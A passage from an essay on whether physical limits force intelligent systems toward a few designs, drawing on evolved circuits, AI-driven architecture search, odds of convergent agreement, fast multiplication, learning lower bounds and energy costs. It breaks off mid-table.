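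Engineers who later analyzed the circuit could explain much of it. They divided it into three parts. The first begins to oscillate when the input falls, and the other two turn its first oscillations into a steady output. But the engineers could not find out how the chip stores the length of time the input was high. The circuit is completely inactive during that time, yet its output reflects the duration within 200 nanoseconds of the input falling. They guessed that charge slowly builds up or drains away somewhere. Neither a simulation nor a copy made of separate chips reproduced the behavior. A specialist can still name the circuit's main parts and say what each is for, so it is recognizable by the working definition.

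Human engineers are unlikely to find such circuits because they split a design into modules and restrict how the modules can affect one another. To design such a circuit on paper, they would instead have to consider the equations for every piece of metal and silicon at once. Thompson thinks his circuit uses much less silicon than a human design would, though he concedes that a genius might prove him wrong. If he is right, engineers missed an efficient design because it didn't fit their methods, as critics of the third premise would expect.

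The same methods also make circuits dependable. Thompson's circuit worked perfectly over the temperature range of about 10 °C that occurred during the run, but made errors outside that range. When Thompson moved the final population to another part of the chip, the best circuit lost about 7 percent of its score. Another member of the population worked almost perfectly there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. But a manufacturer needs one design that works on millions of slightly different chips, which rules out many circuits that physics allows. Thompson proposed testing each circuit on about ten chips at different temperatures, so that the score would reward tolerance of these variations without restricting the search space.

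### Radio chips and gravitational-wave detectors

At very high radio frequencies, the shape of the metal on a chip determines which signals pass through it. According to *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers*, engineers typically choose an arrangement of standard elements and then adjust it through slow trial and error. *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives* (Karahan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that doesn't need a starting arrangement. It divides a surface into small squares, each either metal or empty. A grid of 16 by 16 squares, for example, would allow 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) shapes.

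Simulating the electromagnetic behavior of a shape is slow, so the researchers trained a neural network to predict it from the pattern of squares. A search program then looks for a pattern whose predicted behavior is closest to a target, which specifies how much of a signal should pass between each pair of connections at each frequency. The method takes minutes, and Karahan and colleagues write that it opens up a "previously inaccessible design space". *Does This Count as Alien Technology?*, an article on the electronics site Hackster, lists filters, power splitters and antennas among the parts the method can design. In *Deep Learning Aided Modelling and Inverse Design for Multi-Port Antennas*, Karahan, Shao and Sengupta, from the same group, describe a search for "non-intuitive designs" of antennas.

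The finished shapes look random, and Kaushik Sengupta, who led the research, says people cannot really understand them. Engineers can still use the laws of electromagnetism to calculate what a whole shape will do, but they can't assign a separate job to each part. According to ZME Science, this could make faults harder to trace. The rest of the chip is more familiar, with ordinary transistors connected to the metal shape, which works as, say, a filter or an antenna.

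A search for better gravitational-wave detectors used standard parts but combined them in new ways. Detectors such as LIGO in the United States split a laser beam, send the halves along two perpendicular arms and compare them when they return. A passing gravitational wave changes the arms' lengths very slightly. In 2025 Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari published a search over a large grid of lasers, mirrors and other optical parts with adjustable properties. A mirror that reflects no light is in effect absent, so the program could change a detector's layout by adjusting these properties. It scored each design on its simulated noise in a chosen range of frequencies, with limits on how much laser power the parts had to withstand.

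The researchers released 50 designs that did better in simulation than a planned upgrade of LIGO. For some sources, the best would observe up to 50 times the volume of space, or about 3.7 times as far. The physicists understand only some of the designs. One sends the light around an extra ring, kilometers long, before it reaches the sensor. After months of work, the physicists connected this to a way of reducing quantum noise that Russian theorists had described decades earlier but nobody had tried. These detectors exist only in simulation, so their predicted performance depends on the simulator's accuracy.

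### A learning rule found by machine

None of these devices learns, but automated search has also found learning rules, which are one of the four levels at which brains and machines can be alike. In October 2025, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* that a search had found a better rule for reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns from rewards.

The agent's network produces a policy π, which gives the probability of each action, and two lists of numbers, y and z, that have no meaning in advance. A second network processes a stretch of the agent's experience and sets targets for all three. The agent then adjusts its weights to reduce

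D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z),

where π̂, ŷ and ẑ are the targets and D measures how far an output is from its target. The second network's weights therefore define the learning rule. The search adjusted these weights to increase the rewards of many agents playing 57 Atari games. Rules designed by people also set targets, but usually for predictions with a fixed meaning, such as the total reward to expect. Oh and colleagues kept a prediction of this kind too, so the search didn't have to discover everything.

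The new rule did better on Atari than any existing rule, using agents about the size of those in MuZero, an earlier DeepMind program. It also beat several leading rules on games not used in the search. The researchers could partly explain how it works. The numbers without a preset meaning tend to change sharply before large rewards and before the agent becomes more or less certain of what to do. The rule also uses later predictions to set targets for earlier ones, as many human-designed rules do.

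This result is good evidence that human designers had missed a better learning rule. It is much weaker evidence about architecture, because the agents used ordinary networks and the second network was an LSTM, a design from the 1990s.

### Language models that write architectures

Early programs that searched for architectures looked for the best combination of parts from a fixed list. In newer systems, a language model writes the code for new designs, so the search can in principle include anything a programmer could write.

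Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, used such a system, ASI-ARCH, to improve DeltaNet, a recurrent layer designed by people. Like the recurrent layers in several current language models, DeltaNet keeps a square table of numbers S. It updates the table by correcting errors:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + β(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ.

The part in parentheses is the difference between the new value v and the value the table already gives for the key k. The number β sets how much of this difference to correct.

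In each round, a language model receives summaries of earlier designs and relevant ideas from a collection of about 100 papers. It proposes a new design and writes the code, and the system then trains and tests the resulting network. The score is

⅓ [σ(improvement in training error) + σ(improvement on tests) + judge's rating],

where σ is a function that levels off for large improvements. The judge is another language model, which rates qualities such as efficiency, elegance and novelty.

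ASI-ARCH ran 1,773 experiments with networks of about 20 million weights, and 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet and passed the other checks. The researchers retested about 150 of them with 340 million weights and reported 105 as state of the art. They then trained five with 1.3 billion weights. The best averaged 52.0 percent on 14 tests, compared with 51.0 percent for DeltaNet and 51.4 percent for Mamba2, both designed by humans. But the five new designs trained 18 to 32 percent more slowly than DeltaNet and used 42 to 99 percent more memory, so DeltaNet may still be the better choice when time or memory is short.

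A specialist can easily explain the five designs. Each sends information along several paths, such as one for nearby words and one for distant words, and uses gates to control how much each path contributes. A gate is a learned function that multiplies a signal by a number, usually between 0 and 1. Engineers have used gates since the 1990s. The 105 best designs relied mostly on gates and convolutions and rarely used more exotic parts, such as mechanisms inspired by physics. Xu and colleagues had a language model classify the source of each idea. It attributed 52 percent to human papers, 38 percent to lessons from earlier experiments and 10 percent to the designing model's own originality. Among the 105 best designs, originality accounted for only 7 percent.

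*Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025) describes another system, Genesys, which started with five human designs, including the transformer and Mamba2, and a library of 297 papers. Genesys represented each design as a tree of code units. To make a new design, it replaced a unit 75 percent of the time, combined two designs 20 percent of the time, and started from scratch only 5 percent of the time. It scored designs by their average performance on language tests. Genesys tested 1,062 designs, most of them with only 14 million weights and a few of the best with up to 350 million.

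At that size, the best new design averaged 61.81 percent on nine tests and the transformer 61.78 percent. That new design is itself a transformer with modified attention. Cheng and colleagues emphasize that their designs beat the human ones on six of the nine tests, but those wins are spread over five designs. The five new designs averaged 60.2 percent and the five human designs 60.8 percent.

Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, combined a language model with conventional search in a system called AgentNAS. For each of 17 tasks, such as classifying satellite images, the language model designed a network and marked up to 20 places where a search program could choose among up to eight alternative parts, giving at most about 10¹⁸ combinations. Designs were scored on data held back from training. AgentNAS beat the best published results it was compared with on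 11 tasks. On one task, the search program reduced the error from 45 to 39 percent by replacing some parts and adding others between them. All the parts were recognizable, but the language model hadn't found this combination on its own. Jeong and colleagues included places for extra parts because conventional searches often find useful additions that a human designer wouldn't make.

In *An Agentic AI Scientific Community for Automated Neural Operator Discovery*, Loo and Braga-Neto (2026) compared language models with simple search rules for designing neural networks that approximate the solutions of equations, such as those for fluid flow. Each network is a stack of two to eight blocks chosen from five known types, which allows nearly 490,000 stacks, not counting choices of width and other settings. Each design's score depends mostly on accuracy. The language model mixed block types in 99.8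 percent of its decisions, partly because its instructions encouraged diversity, while the simple rules often settled on a single type.

The two methods were about equally accurate on all five problems. This counts somewhat against the reply's second premise, because quite different stacks performed about equally well even in such a limited search space. Loo and Braga-Neto describe the mixed designs as economical, but those designs had fewer weights than the others on only two of the five problems.

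In the longest of these searches by calendar time, a single agent worked on one problem for about ten weeks. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, asked it to improve the accuracy of an image classifier that applies attention to the features of an image instead of its positions. The agent could eventually change any of the code as long as the classifier kept this form of attention. On a small image collection, accuracy rose from 70 to 97 percent. About 80 percent of the gain came from the first successful change, which added the processing layers found in every transformer. On a much larger collection, 18 experiments improved accuracy by only 0.26 percentage points.

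Safdar and Saadeldin say the agent selected and adapted published ideas rather than inventing new ones. They report that the agent overturned a standard design choice by finding that one attention head works better than several when attention applies to features. But their table lists a 2021 design that they say used a single head for the same reason.

The table compares how new the results are, how large the networks were and how often the researchers repeated their experiments.

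| Search | New or recombined | Largest networks tested | Repeat experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | New learning rule, ordinary architecture | About the size of MuZero's | Tests on many games; code and learned rule available |
| ASI-ARCH | New combinations of known parts | 1.3 billion weights | Two shorter runs of the search |
| Genesys | Variants and combinations of known designs | 350 million weights | Runs with parts of the system removed |
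| AgentNAS | New combinations of known parts | Small enough to train on an 11-gigabyte GPU | Ten runs on six of the 17 tasks |
| Loo and Braga-Neto | Combinations of five known block types | A few million weights | Three runs for each problem |
| Safdar and Saadeldin | Adaptations of published ideas | 27 million weights | None |

The original teams ran all the repeat experiments in the table, so the results still need independent replication. They also need tests at larger sizes, because DeepSeek-V3 has about 500 times as many weights as the largest ASI-ARCH network, and MiniMax found that hybrids that looked good in small tests did worse at scale.

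### Familiar designs and the breadth of the design space

These language models could write almost any code and still produced gates, convolutions and attention. A supporter of the reply could cite this as evidence that few other efficient designs exist, but that argument fails because the searches were not independent of earlier human work.

Language models learn about architectures from human papers. When an agent adds a gate because many papers recommend gates, it repeats part of the search that engineers already did. Removing the library from Genesys reduced its improvement over the first 300 designs from 4.1 to 3.4 percentage points, but the language models still retained whatever they had learned from papers in training. Safdar and Saadeldin found that their agent kept returning to a small set of familiar, widely cited papers, even though it could search the literature.

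The agents also start from human code. ASI-ARCH modified DeltaNet, and 95 percent of Genesys's steps modified or combined existing designs. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent kept a change only if it improved accuracy right away, so it couldn't keep a change that would help only after several others. Lenski's bacteria faced a similar obstacle before they could feed on citrate. The agent sometimes wrote that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family" and then proposed another small variation.

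Even if an agent wrote a radically different design, the search system might reject it. ASI-ARCH discards any design whose training error is more than 10 percent below DeltaNet's, because such a large improvement usually means the network has access to the answers. It also stops designs that train at less than half DeltaNet's speed. Its judge scores designs on a scale whose top mark corresponds to Gated DeltaNet, another human design, although Gated DeltaNet did slightly worse than DeltaNet in the 1.3-billion-weight tests. Genesys accepts only networks that backpropagation can train. These checks are sensible ways to save computing time and catch mistakes, but they keep the search close to known designs.

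The results are still some evidence for the reply. ASI-ARCH tried more exotic parts, and they were less common among its best designs. But each design was trained only briefly and at a small size, and an unfamiliar mechanism may need more adjustment than a familiar one to work well.

An older experiment is better evidence because it didn't use a language model, which could have learned about neural networks from its training text. In 2020 Esteban Real and colleagues at Google evolved learning programs from basic mathematical operations, starting with empty programs. The search found two-layer neural networks trained by backpropagation. This suggests that neural networks are easy to find even without prior knowledge of them. However, the task was to tell apart two kinds of small image, and the available operations included the vector and matrix calculations that neural networks use. Jeong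 and colleagues describe the resources this approach requires as prohibitive.

Agents may rely less on human papers and code as AI systems do more research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February.

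### Strange circuits and the prospect of alien minds

Thompson's circuit and the radio chips, which someone who expects alien designs could cite instead, had small, well-defined tasks, and programs could score each candidate quickly. Thompson's program ran roughly 250,000 tests of five seconds each. ASI-ARCH used about 10,000 GPU-hours for its 1,773 small networks, or between five and six GPU-hours per network. At that rate, 250,000 tests would take about 1.4 million GPU-hours. A single training run of Llama 3.1 405B took about 31 million GPU-hours, so nobody could test hundreds of thousands of designs at that size.

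A program can reduce the number of full tests by predicting which designs will work, as Karahan and colleagues' program did. For a radio chip, the program predicts how a small piece of metal responds to signals, and researchers can use known equations to simulate as many training examples as their computing resources allow. Designers have no comparable equations for predicting how well a new AI architecture will reason after months of training. They can test small versions instead, but some abilities appear only in larger models, and a design's ranking can change with size.

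Search by small changes also needs a score that rewards partial success. Thompson's earlier attempts failed when he scored only whether the output was above or below a threshold. He succeeded after measuring the average voltage, because a circuit could then improve a little at a time. Designers can measure small improvements in how well a language model predicts text, but a similar score is harder to find for abilities such as long-term planning, at which most early designs would fail completely.

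The strangest feature of Thompson's circuit also depended on the physical details of one chip. An AI system that runs as software on thousands of digital chips can't easily use such details, because chip designers make sure that programs behave the same way on every chip. A designer could give up this uniformity and evolve a separate physical network on each chip, but each network would need its own training or adjustment, and copying a trained network to another machine would be much harder.

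## What known designs can show about unknown ones

The reply's second premise is that physical and computational limits leave few efficient designs. Its supporters infer this largely from the third premise, that separate searches have arrived at the same designs. If many efficient designs existed, the searches would presumably have found different ones. The strength of this inference depends on how independent the searches were and which designs they could have reached.

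### A simple model of agreement

Suppose that N forms of design do a job equally well and that a search is equally likely to end at any of them. The first search can end anywhere. Each later one matches it with probability 1/N, so k independent searches all agree with probability

(1/N)ᵏ⁻¹ = N¹⁻ᵏ.

If ten forms are possible and equally likely, four independent searches have a 1 in 1,000 chance of all finding the same one. If only one form is possible, they are certain to agree. Agreement among all four therefore favors one form over ten by 1,000 to 1. Multiplying this ratio by the prior odds gives the new odds, so someone who had thought ten forms 20 times as likely as one would now favor one form by 50 to 1.

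Now suppose there is a probability b that something the searches share, such as common ancestry or copying, makes them agree however many forms exist. The probability of agreement becomes

b + (1 − b) N¹⁻ᵏ.

If b is 50 percent, ten forms produce agreement with probability 0.5005, so agreement favors one form over ten by only about 2 to 1, instead of 1,000 to 1. The same person would still think ten forms about ten times as likely as one. The table gives these odds for other cases.

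| Chance of a shared bias | 2 searches agree | 4 searches agree | 10 searches agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 | 1 billion to 1 |
| 1 percent | 9 to 1 | 91 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| 10 percent | 5 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 50 percent | 1.8 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

Extra searches soon stop helping because the odds can never exceed 1/b, where b is the chance that the searches share a bias. If that chance is 10 percent, ten searches give no better odds than two searches with no chance of a shared bias.

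Nobody can measure b, but much of the argument over convergence is about its size. In the comments under *Brain Efficiency*, Byrnes wrote that the similar efficiency of brains and deep networks was "pretty weak evidence" against a third kind of algorithm that beats both. Cannell answered that technology and evolution are different search processes, that researchers had tried many other approaches, and that evolution had come close to the optimum on so many other measures that people should expect the same here. The failed approaches do lower b, since they show that engineers weren't only copying the brain. But the successful approach began with a model of the neuron, so a shared bias seems likely for the basic unit. It seems less likely for features such as modular wiring, which chip designers didn't take from animals.

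The model also assumes that every form is equally easy to reach. If ten forms exist, but a search ends at one of them 91 percent of the time and at each of the others 1 percent of the time, four independent searches have about a 69 percent chance of all reaching the same form. They would be certain to do so if only one form existed, so their agreement would favor that possibility by only about 1.5 to 1.

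The formula leaves out forms that a search can never reach, so there could be none of them or a million. Agreement is evidence about the number of forms that a certain kind of search can reach, which may be far smaller than the number that exist. The physicist Arthur Eddington described a similar mistake, in which a scientist trawls the sea with a net of two-inch mesh and concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long.

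The result also depends on how much detail counts as part of a design's form. All animals with nervous systems share a form if "form" means any network of simple units, but most pairs of animals in the earlier comparison differ if it includes the detailed wiring. A single difference between two efficient designs is enough to show that at least two efficient forms exist.

The choice of tasks can create agreement too. One commenter on Cannell's essay pointed out that people first gave computers the jobs brains are hopeless at, such as arithmetic, where even vacuum tubes were an improvement. Cannell classes these jobs as traditional computer science and defines general AI as doing what the brain does very efficiently. The commenter asked what would happen if someone found an excellent algorithm for extracting physical laws from data that contained nothing like a neural network. If people then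 reclassified that job as traditional computer science too, the jobs left for general AI would always be those where brain-like methods work best.

### Designs beyond evolution's reach

Evolution can build a design only if the organisms at each step towards it survive and reproduce, whereas an engineer can make several changes at once. Suppose a better circuit requires three particular mutations, each harmful without the other two. A mutation at a given position in human DNA occurs in roughly one birth in 100 million, so all three occur together in about one birth in 10²⁴. With a million births per generation, that would take about 10¹⁸ generations. Real populations do somewhat better, because a mildly harmful mutation can persist until the next one occurs, but the wait still grows steeply with the number of mutations required.

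Old layouts can persist for the same reason. In mammals, the nerve that controls most muscles of the voice box runs from the brain down into the chest, loops around a large artery and comes back up the neck. The route was direct in our fish-like ancestors, which had no neck. In a giraffe, the detour is several meters long. A shorter route would save material and time, but evolution apparently could not reach it through a series of small, viable changes.

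Cells also can't make every material. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* considered what would happen if nerve fibers had copper cores. A fiber has a core of salty fluid inside a fatty, insulating sheath, and the charge needed to send a signal along each millimeter is proportional to

1 ÷ ln(D/d),

where D is the width of the sheath and d the width of the core. D is typically about twice d, so the logarithm is 0.69. Copper conducts about 100 million times better than the fluid, so a wire one ten-thousandth as wide would have the same resistance. Filling the rest of the space with insulation raises the logarithm to 9.9 and cuts the charge about 14-fold. After allowing for gaps in the sheath, the commenter put the energy saving at a factor of 12.5.

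This estimate is too optimistic. Many fibers are only about a micrometer wide, so the copper wire would be thinner than an atom. But a wire one-hundredth as wide as the core would still reduce the charge by a factor of seven or eight. The commenter conceded that "putting copper into cells ends badly". Nerve signals are also moving ions, not electrons, so the wire would need electrodes to convert the signal at each end. Cannell replied that the brain's wiring is already close to the limit for ordinary signaling, so new materials would change little unless the brain also shrank. His critics reject that limit. Even if he is right about energy, metal wires carry signals far faster than nerve fibers, and evolution had no way to produce them.

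Evolution also worked under different constraints from an engineer. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo says he thinks our brains would look the same even if a very simple network ten times their size could do everything they do. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy, slow the animal down and make birth harder. A childhood ten times longer would expose the child to predators and accidents for ten times as long. Evolution would therefore still have produced a compact, intricate brain full of instincts and shortcuts. In the model above, the brain's intricacy gives odds of 1 to 1, because it is equally likely whether or not a simple alternative exists.

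Kokotajlo makes this argument to estimate how soon powerful AI might arrive, but it applies equally to the range of possible designs. It limits what we can infer from the brain's efficiency, because the evolutionary pressures that made the brain efficient may not apply to a designer with a data center. The argument doesn't show that the simple network would work.

Another commenter doubted that the human brain is near any limit on intelligence. The commenter argued that humans were the first species to cross the threshold at which technology accumulates, and that civilization followed almost at once, so we may be about the least intelligent species that could have built one. Cannell agreed that being first is little evidence about the limits of biology. He wrote that finding those limits requires identifying the physical limits and measuring how close brains come to them. This method is better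 than counting agreements between designs because it doesn't depend on which designs anyone has tried, but it works only for quantities that physics limits.

### Gaps in the map of cognition

Biologists sometimes study unrealized designs by mapping the possibilities and asking why parts of the map are empty. In 1966 David Raup described coiled shells with a few geometric measurements and found that real shells fill only part of the possible range. In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) draw similar maps for systems that sense, process and respond to information.

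The first map covers systems without brains, such as bacteria, slime molds and lab-grown tissues, and places them by spatial, computational and developmental complexity. The second covers animals with nervous systems and artificial agents. Its axes are computational complexity, the strength of interactions between agents, and agency, which is roughly how much a system's own choices affect its survival. The third covers pairs of humans and AI systems. On all three maps, known systems form clusters separated by large gaps.

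Solé and colleagues attribute the gaps to evolutionary history, physical constraints and the limits of human design. They write that the empty regions in the first map "do not indicate impossible forms of cognition". Evolution has used a narrow set of workable designs, and laboratories favor familiar materials, timescales and methods of control. A gap due to physics should stay empty, but one due to history or habit may fill once someone tries to build a system there. The maps don't show which cause produced each gap, though two of the gaps offer some clues.

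One gap among known designs is the lack of artificial systems with much agency. An animal dies if it acts badly enough, but people can copy, pause or restart a program, and they usually set its goals. The gap is mostly due to how people choose to build and run machines. Nothing in physics prevents an engineer from building a machine whose survival depends on what it does, whether or not that would be wise.

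The other gap has already closed. For most of the history of computing, no machine could hold long, flexible conversations with people on abstract subjects, so that region of the third map was nearly empty. Large language models filled it within a few years, which shows that no physical limit had kept it empty. But these models were transformers, built from parts that specialists knew well, so a new region of the map can fill without a new kind of architecture.

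Evidence from living tissue is also mixed. Clumps of brain cells usually stay poorly organized in a uniform environment, but they can form layers like those of the cortex when a device passes fluid through them. The changed growth conditions produced an arrangement the cells had not otherwise reached, though it was a familiar one. Solé and colleagues also note that unusual systems keep showing unexpected abilities that behavioral scientists still recognize. This is some evidence that new systems will behave in familiar ways, but a system's behavior is a poor guide to its architecture.

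The maps can't show how many designs remain undiscovered. Positions on them are only relative, so the size of a gap has no definite meaning. The axes also describe a system's abilities and organization in general terms, so two systems with quite different architectures could occupy the same point.

In 2022, Solé and Seoane argued that there is a limited set of design principles. The newer work is compatible with this, since a few principles can combine in many ways, but it makes inferring possible designs from observed ones seem less reliable.

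### Karatsuba's faster multiplication

Multiplication shows that people can agree on a method for a long time while a much better one exists. In 1960 Andrei Kolmogorov, one of the leading mathematicians of the century, conjectured at a Moscow seminar that multiplying two n-digit numbers must take about n² steps. The method taught in schools takes that many because it multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other. Anatoly Karatsuba, a student at the seminar, later explained that Kolmogorov probably made the conjecture because people had multiplied in about n² steps throughout history and would have found a faster method if one existed.

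Karatsuba found one within a week. Split each number into two halves, so that the numbers are 10ᵐa + b and 10ᵐc + d. Their product is

10²ᵐac + 10ᵐ(ad + bc) + bd.

This seems to require four smaller multiplications: ac, ad, bc and bd. But the middle term can come from a single new one, because

ad + bc = (a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd.

For 47 × 86, a = 4, b = 7, c = 8 and d = 6, so ac = 32, bd = 42 and (4 + 7)(8 + 6) = 154. The middle term is 154 − 32 − 42 = 80, and the product is 3,200 + 800 + 42 = 4,042.

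Using three multiplications instead of four is a small saving, but it compounds when the method splits the halves again. For numbers with 1,024 digits, ten rounds of splitting reduce the one-digit multiplications from just over a million to about 59,000, though the method also needs some extra additions. For n-digit numbers, the number of steps grows as n to the power 1.585. In 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven announced a method whose number of steps grows only as n log n, and nobody has proved that this is the minimum.

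Each elementary step used as much energy as before, so no limit on the energy of a single operation could have revealed this saving.

Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, and the history of that operation is similar. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2 by 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method twice to 4 by 4 matrices takes 49 multiplications. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a search system from Google DeepMind, found a way to do it in 48 when the entries are complex numbers. Most AI software still uses the ordinary method, which is more accurate and suits the way GPUs move data. This supports Cannell's point that a count of operations can mislead, because extra demands on memory may cancel the gain from doing fewer operations.

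The human brain provides another example of better algorithms on the same hardware. One commenter on *Brain Efficiency* argued that mathematicians such as Srinivasa Ramanujan and John von Neumann must have been running better algorithms, because they got far better results than most people from much the same hardware. Differences in biology may explain part of the gap, but education alone can greatly reduce the effort a calculation takes. Cannell excluded such learned methods from his assessment of the brain's efficiency.

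A commenter asked Cannell to imagine an algorithm that did everything the brain does using a millionth of the computation. Cannell answered that such an algorithm probably doesn't exist, and that the burden of proof is on anyone who thinks it does. The commenter replied that the evidence shows only that the algorithm, if it exists, is obscure enough that neither evolution nor people have found it. The commenter also admitted having little evidence that it does exist, so the question came down largely to prior beliefs, as it could have for fast multiplication in 1960.

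### Lower bounds for learning

A proved lower bound would be much stronger evidence than a conjecture, because it would apply to every algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. *Brain Efficiency* comes closest to offering one for learning. Cannell argues that a machine performing N steps can test at most about N candidate models of its data. If good models are spread evenly among the candidates, the machine's error should fall as a power of the computing it uses. Deep networks follow such power laws, so he places them and the brain in the best possible class of learner.

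The first step fails because a learner doesn't always have to test candidates one at a time. Suppose a panel has 100 switches and a lamp. A hidden rule selects some of the switches, and the lamp lights when an odd number of the selected switches are on. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible rules, far too many to test one at a time. But each setting of the switches, together with the state of the lamp, gives a simple equation. Slightly more than 100 random examples are usually enough to determine the rule, and the elimination method from school algebra solves the equations in about a million steps. At each stage, the equations represent all the rules that fit the examples used so far.

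The same problem shows that a bound on one kind of algorithm may not apply to another. In the 1990s Michael Kearns proved that methods which learn only from averages over many examples need an astronomical number of examples to find the hidden rule. Ordinary neural network training works roughly this way and also struggles with the problem. The bound does not apply to elimination, which uses each example exactly. But elimination breaks down if the lamp gives a wrong reading one time in ten, and nobody knows an efficient replacement. Real data are noisy, so elimination may not work on the tasks that matter for AI.

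Some bounds do hold for every method. In 2016 Ran Raz proved that any learner solving the noiseless switch problem needs either memory that grows with the square of the number of switches or a number of examples that grows exponentially. This tradeoff applies to brains, chips and machines nobody has imagined. It resembles the limits in the reply's first premise, but it restricts only how much memory a learner needs, not how the memory works or how the machine uses it.

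No comparable theorem covers vision, language or scientific research. To prove one, mathematicians would first need an exact description of the task, which nobody has. Power laws can't replace such a theorem, because two learners can follow power laws with very different exponents. If error falls as computing to the power −0.05, halving the error takes about a million times as much computing, compared with about a thousand times for an exponent of −0.1. Finding that brains and networks both follow power laws wouldn't show that either has the best exponent.

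### Designers who can afford waste

The fourth premise is that more capable designers face the same resource constraints, which push them towards efficiency. In 2023 Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind LessWrong, objected that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory. A large power plant produces about a gigawatt, enough for 100 million brains at 10 watts each. He saw no reason for a machine with that much power available to match the brain's energy use per operation.

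Cannell replied that he already expected any superintelligence to be the size of a factory, and asked Habryka to estimate how much computing his version would need. He added that the figure of 100 million brains assumes hardware as efficient as the brain, which would take enormous progress. Habryka answered that the real bottlenecks were algorithms and the supply of chips. Cannell thought these were hard to separate from energy, because smaller components save both space and power, and power becomes the tighter constraint as components stop shrinking.

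Another participant calculated how much computation a larger model could need. Suppose that training a human-level AI takes 10²⁸ operations. Under a common rule for language models, training data should grow in proportion to the model's size, so the number of operations grows with the square of that size. A model 10,000 times larger would need 10³⁶ operations, which would take one B200 about 7 trillion years at peak speed. Substituting size for good design therefore takes an enormous amount of computation, at least with present training methods. But this would also give a rich designer a strong reason to look for a different method.

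Energy matters more when a designer wants many minds. A reply in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* put the world's power production at under 5 terawatts, a figure that fits electricity alone. Five terawatts would run 250 million AIs at 20 kilowatts each, or 500 billion at the brain's 10 watts. A designer who wanted hundreds of billions of AIs would care a great deal about efficiency, while one who wanted a few thousand excellent researchers might care little about the cost of electricity.

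Cannell and Kokotajlo argued over the same point in the comments on *Brain Efficiency*. Kokotajlo wrote that energy efficiency was as irrelevant to predicting the future of AI as "cheese efficiency." A machine that ate a billion kilograms of cheese a second would be impractical, but no sensible design comes close. Cannell called the claim almost obviously false, since a machine that used a billion times the brain's energy would cost too much to train. But both agreed that using a hundred or a thousand times the brain's energy would not stop anyone from building a machine. If so, designers could choose from anything within that range, which might include many kinds of design even if only one kind is at the efficiency frontier.

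Aircraft are the usual example of a design that succeeded without matching nature's efficiency. The commenter who compared birds with airplanes suggested that the main value of a machine may be that it lets people change the measure of efficiency, for example from calories to hours. The figures for flight partly support this. According to AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of wandering albatross flight* (2020), the bird moves 1.4 to 3.0 kilograms one meter for each joule. The Wright brothers' first airplane launched an industry, yet AI Impacts puts it at only 0.02 to 0.06 on the same measure, which makes the albatross at least 20 times as efficient.

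Modern aircraft waste less energy than earlier ones did. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* found that a Boeing 747, an albatross and a monarch butterfly scored "surprisingly similarly" on distance times weight per unit of energy. The 747's clear advantage is its speed, which is about 20 times the albatross's. For gliding birds and comparable drones, the measurements are too uncertain to show which is more efficient.

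The three fliers can support either side. Their similar scores show that different designs can be about equally efficient. A bird flaps its wings for both lift and thrust, while an airliner has fixed wings for lift and engines for thrust. But all three have wings, and someone who knew only birds could probably work out what an airliner's wings and tail are for, though the engines would take longer.

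Cannell accepted that electricity is cheap but answered that computing is expensive. He estimated that, at the prices of the time, renting hardware for a human-level AI would cost about $5,000 a year on consumer chips and $20,000 or more on data-center chips. The AI might cost a tenth as much as a programmer but save almost nothing on the lowest-paid work. If such AI existed, buyers would also bid up the price of chips until factories caught up with demand. These prices are out of date, but designers would still economize on whatever resource is scarce. A designer short of chips would save computing time, even with energy to spare.

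Waste doesn't necessarily make designs stranger, either. Kokotajlo argues that having more power available makes a working design easier to find. He found that powered flight arrived about when engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle, and he expects that engines a hundred times better would have let very crude aircraft fly. Similarly, a designer with abundant computing power might just enlarge a known network. So the objection from cheap energy weakens the reply's argument but doesn't show that its conclusion is false.

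### Whether better designers are more constrained

The best defense of the fourth premise is that a more capable designer would come closer to the efficient frontier than we do, so physical limits would constrain it more. There are thousands of ways to pack a suitcase loosely, but far fewer ways to fit the same contents into the smallest possible case. Human engineers still have plenty of room to make choices out of habit and convenience, and a better designer would have less.

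This is a good argument that better designers have fewer acceptable options, but those options may not look like ours. Suppose a million designs work. We accept any in the top 10 percent, while a better designer accepts only the best ten. Those ten may all be of one kind or of ten different kinds, and our own designs may not be among them.

Getting closer to the optimum can lead to a familiar pattern or away from one, depending on the problem. Packing equal squares into the smallest possible square box shows both outcomes. A neat grid is optimal for 16 squares. With 17, a grid needs a box five squares wide, but the best known arrangement fits in a box about 4.68 squares wide, with many of the squares tilted at odd angles and irregular gaps between them.

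The defense therefore works only if the frontier is small, meaning that its designs are of only a few kinds, including the kinds we know. We must also know the designer's objective, because the best design depends on what the designer wants to save. The table shows three imaginary designs, none of which beats another on both energy and time. The total cost of each design is the energy it uses times the price of energy, plus the time it takes times the price of time.

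| Design | Energy used | Time taken | Cost if energy is ten times as expensive | Cost if both prices are equal | Cost if time is ten times as expensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 20 | 11 | 101 |
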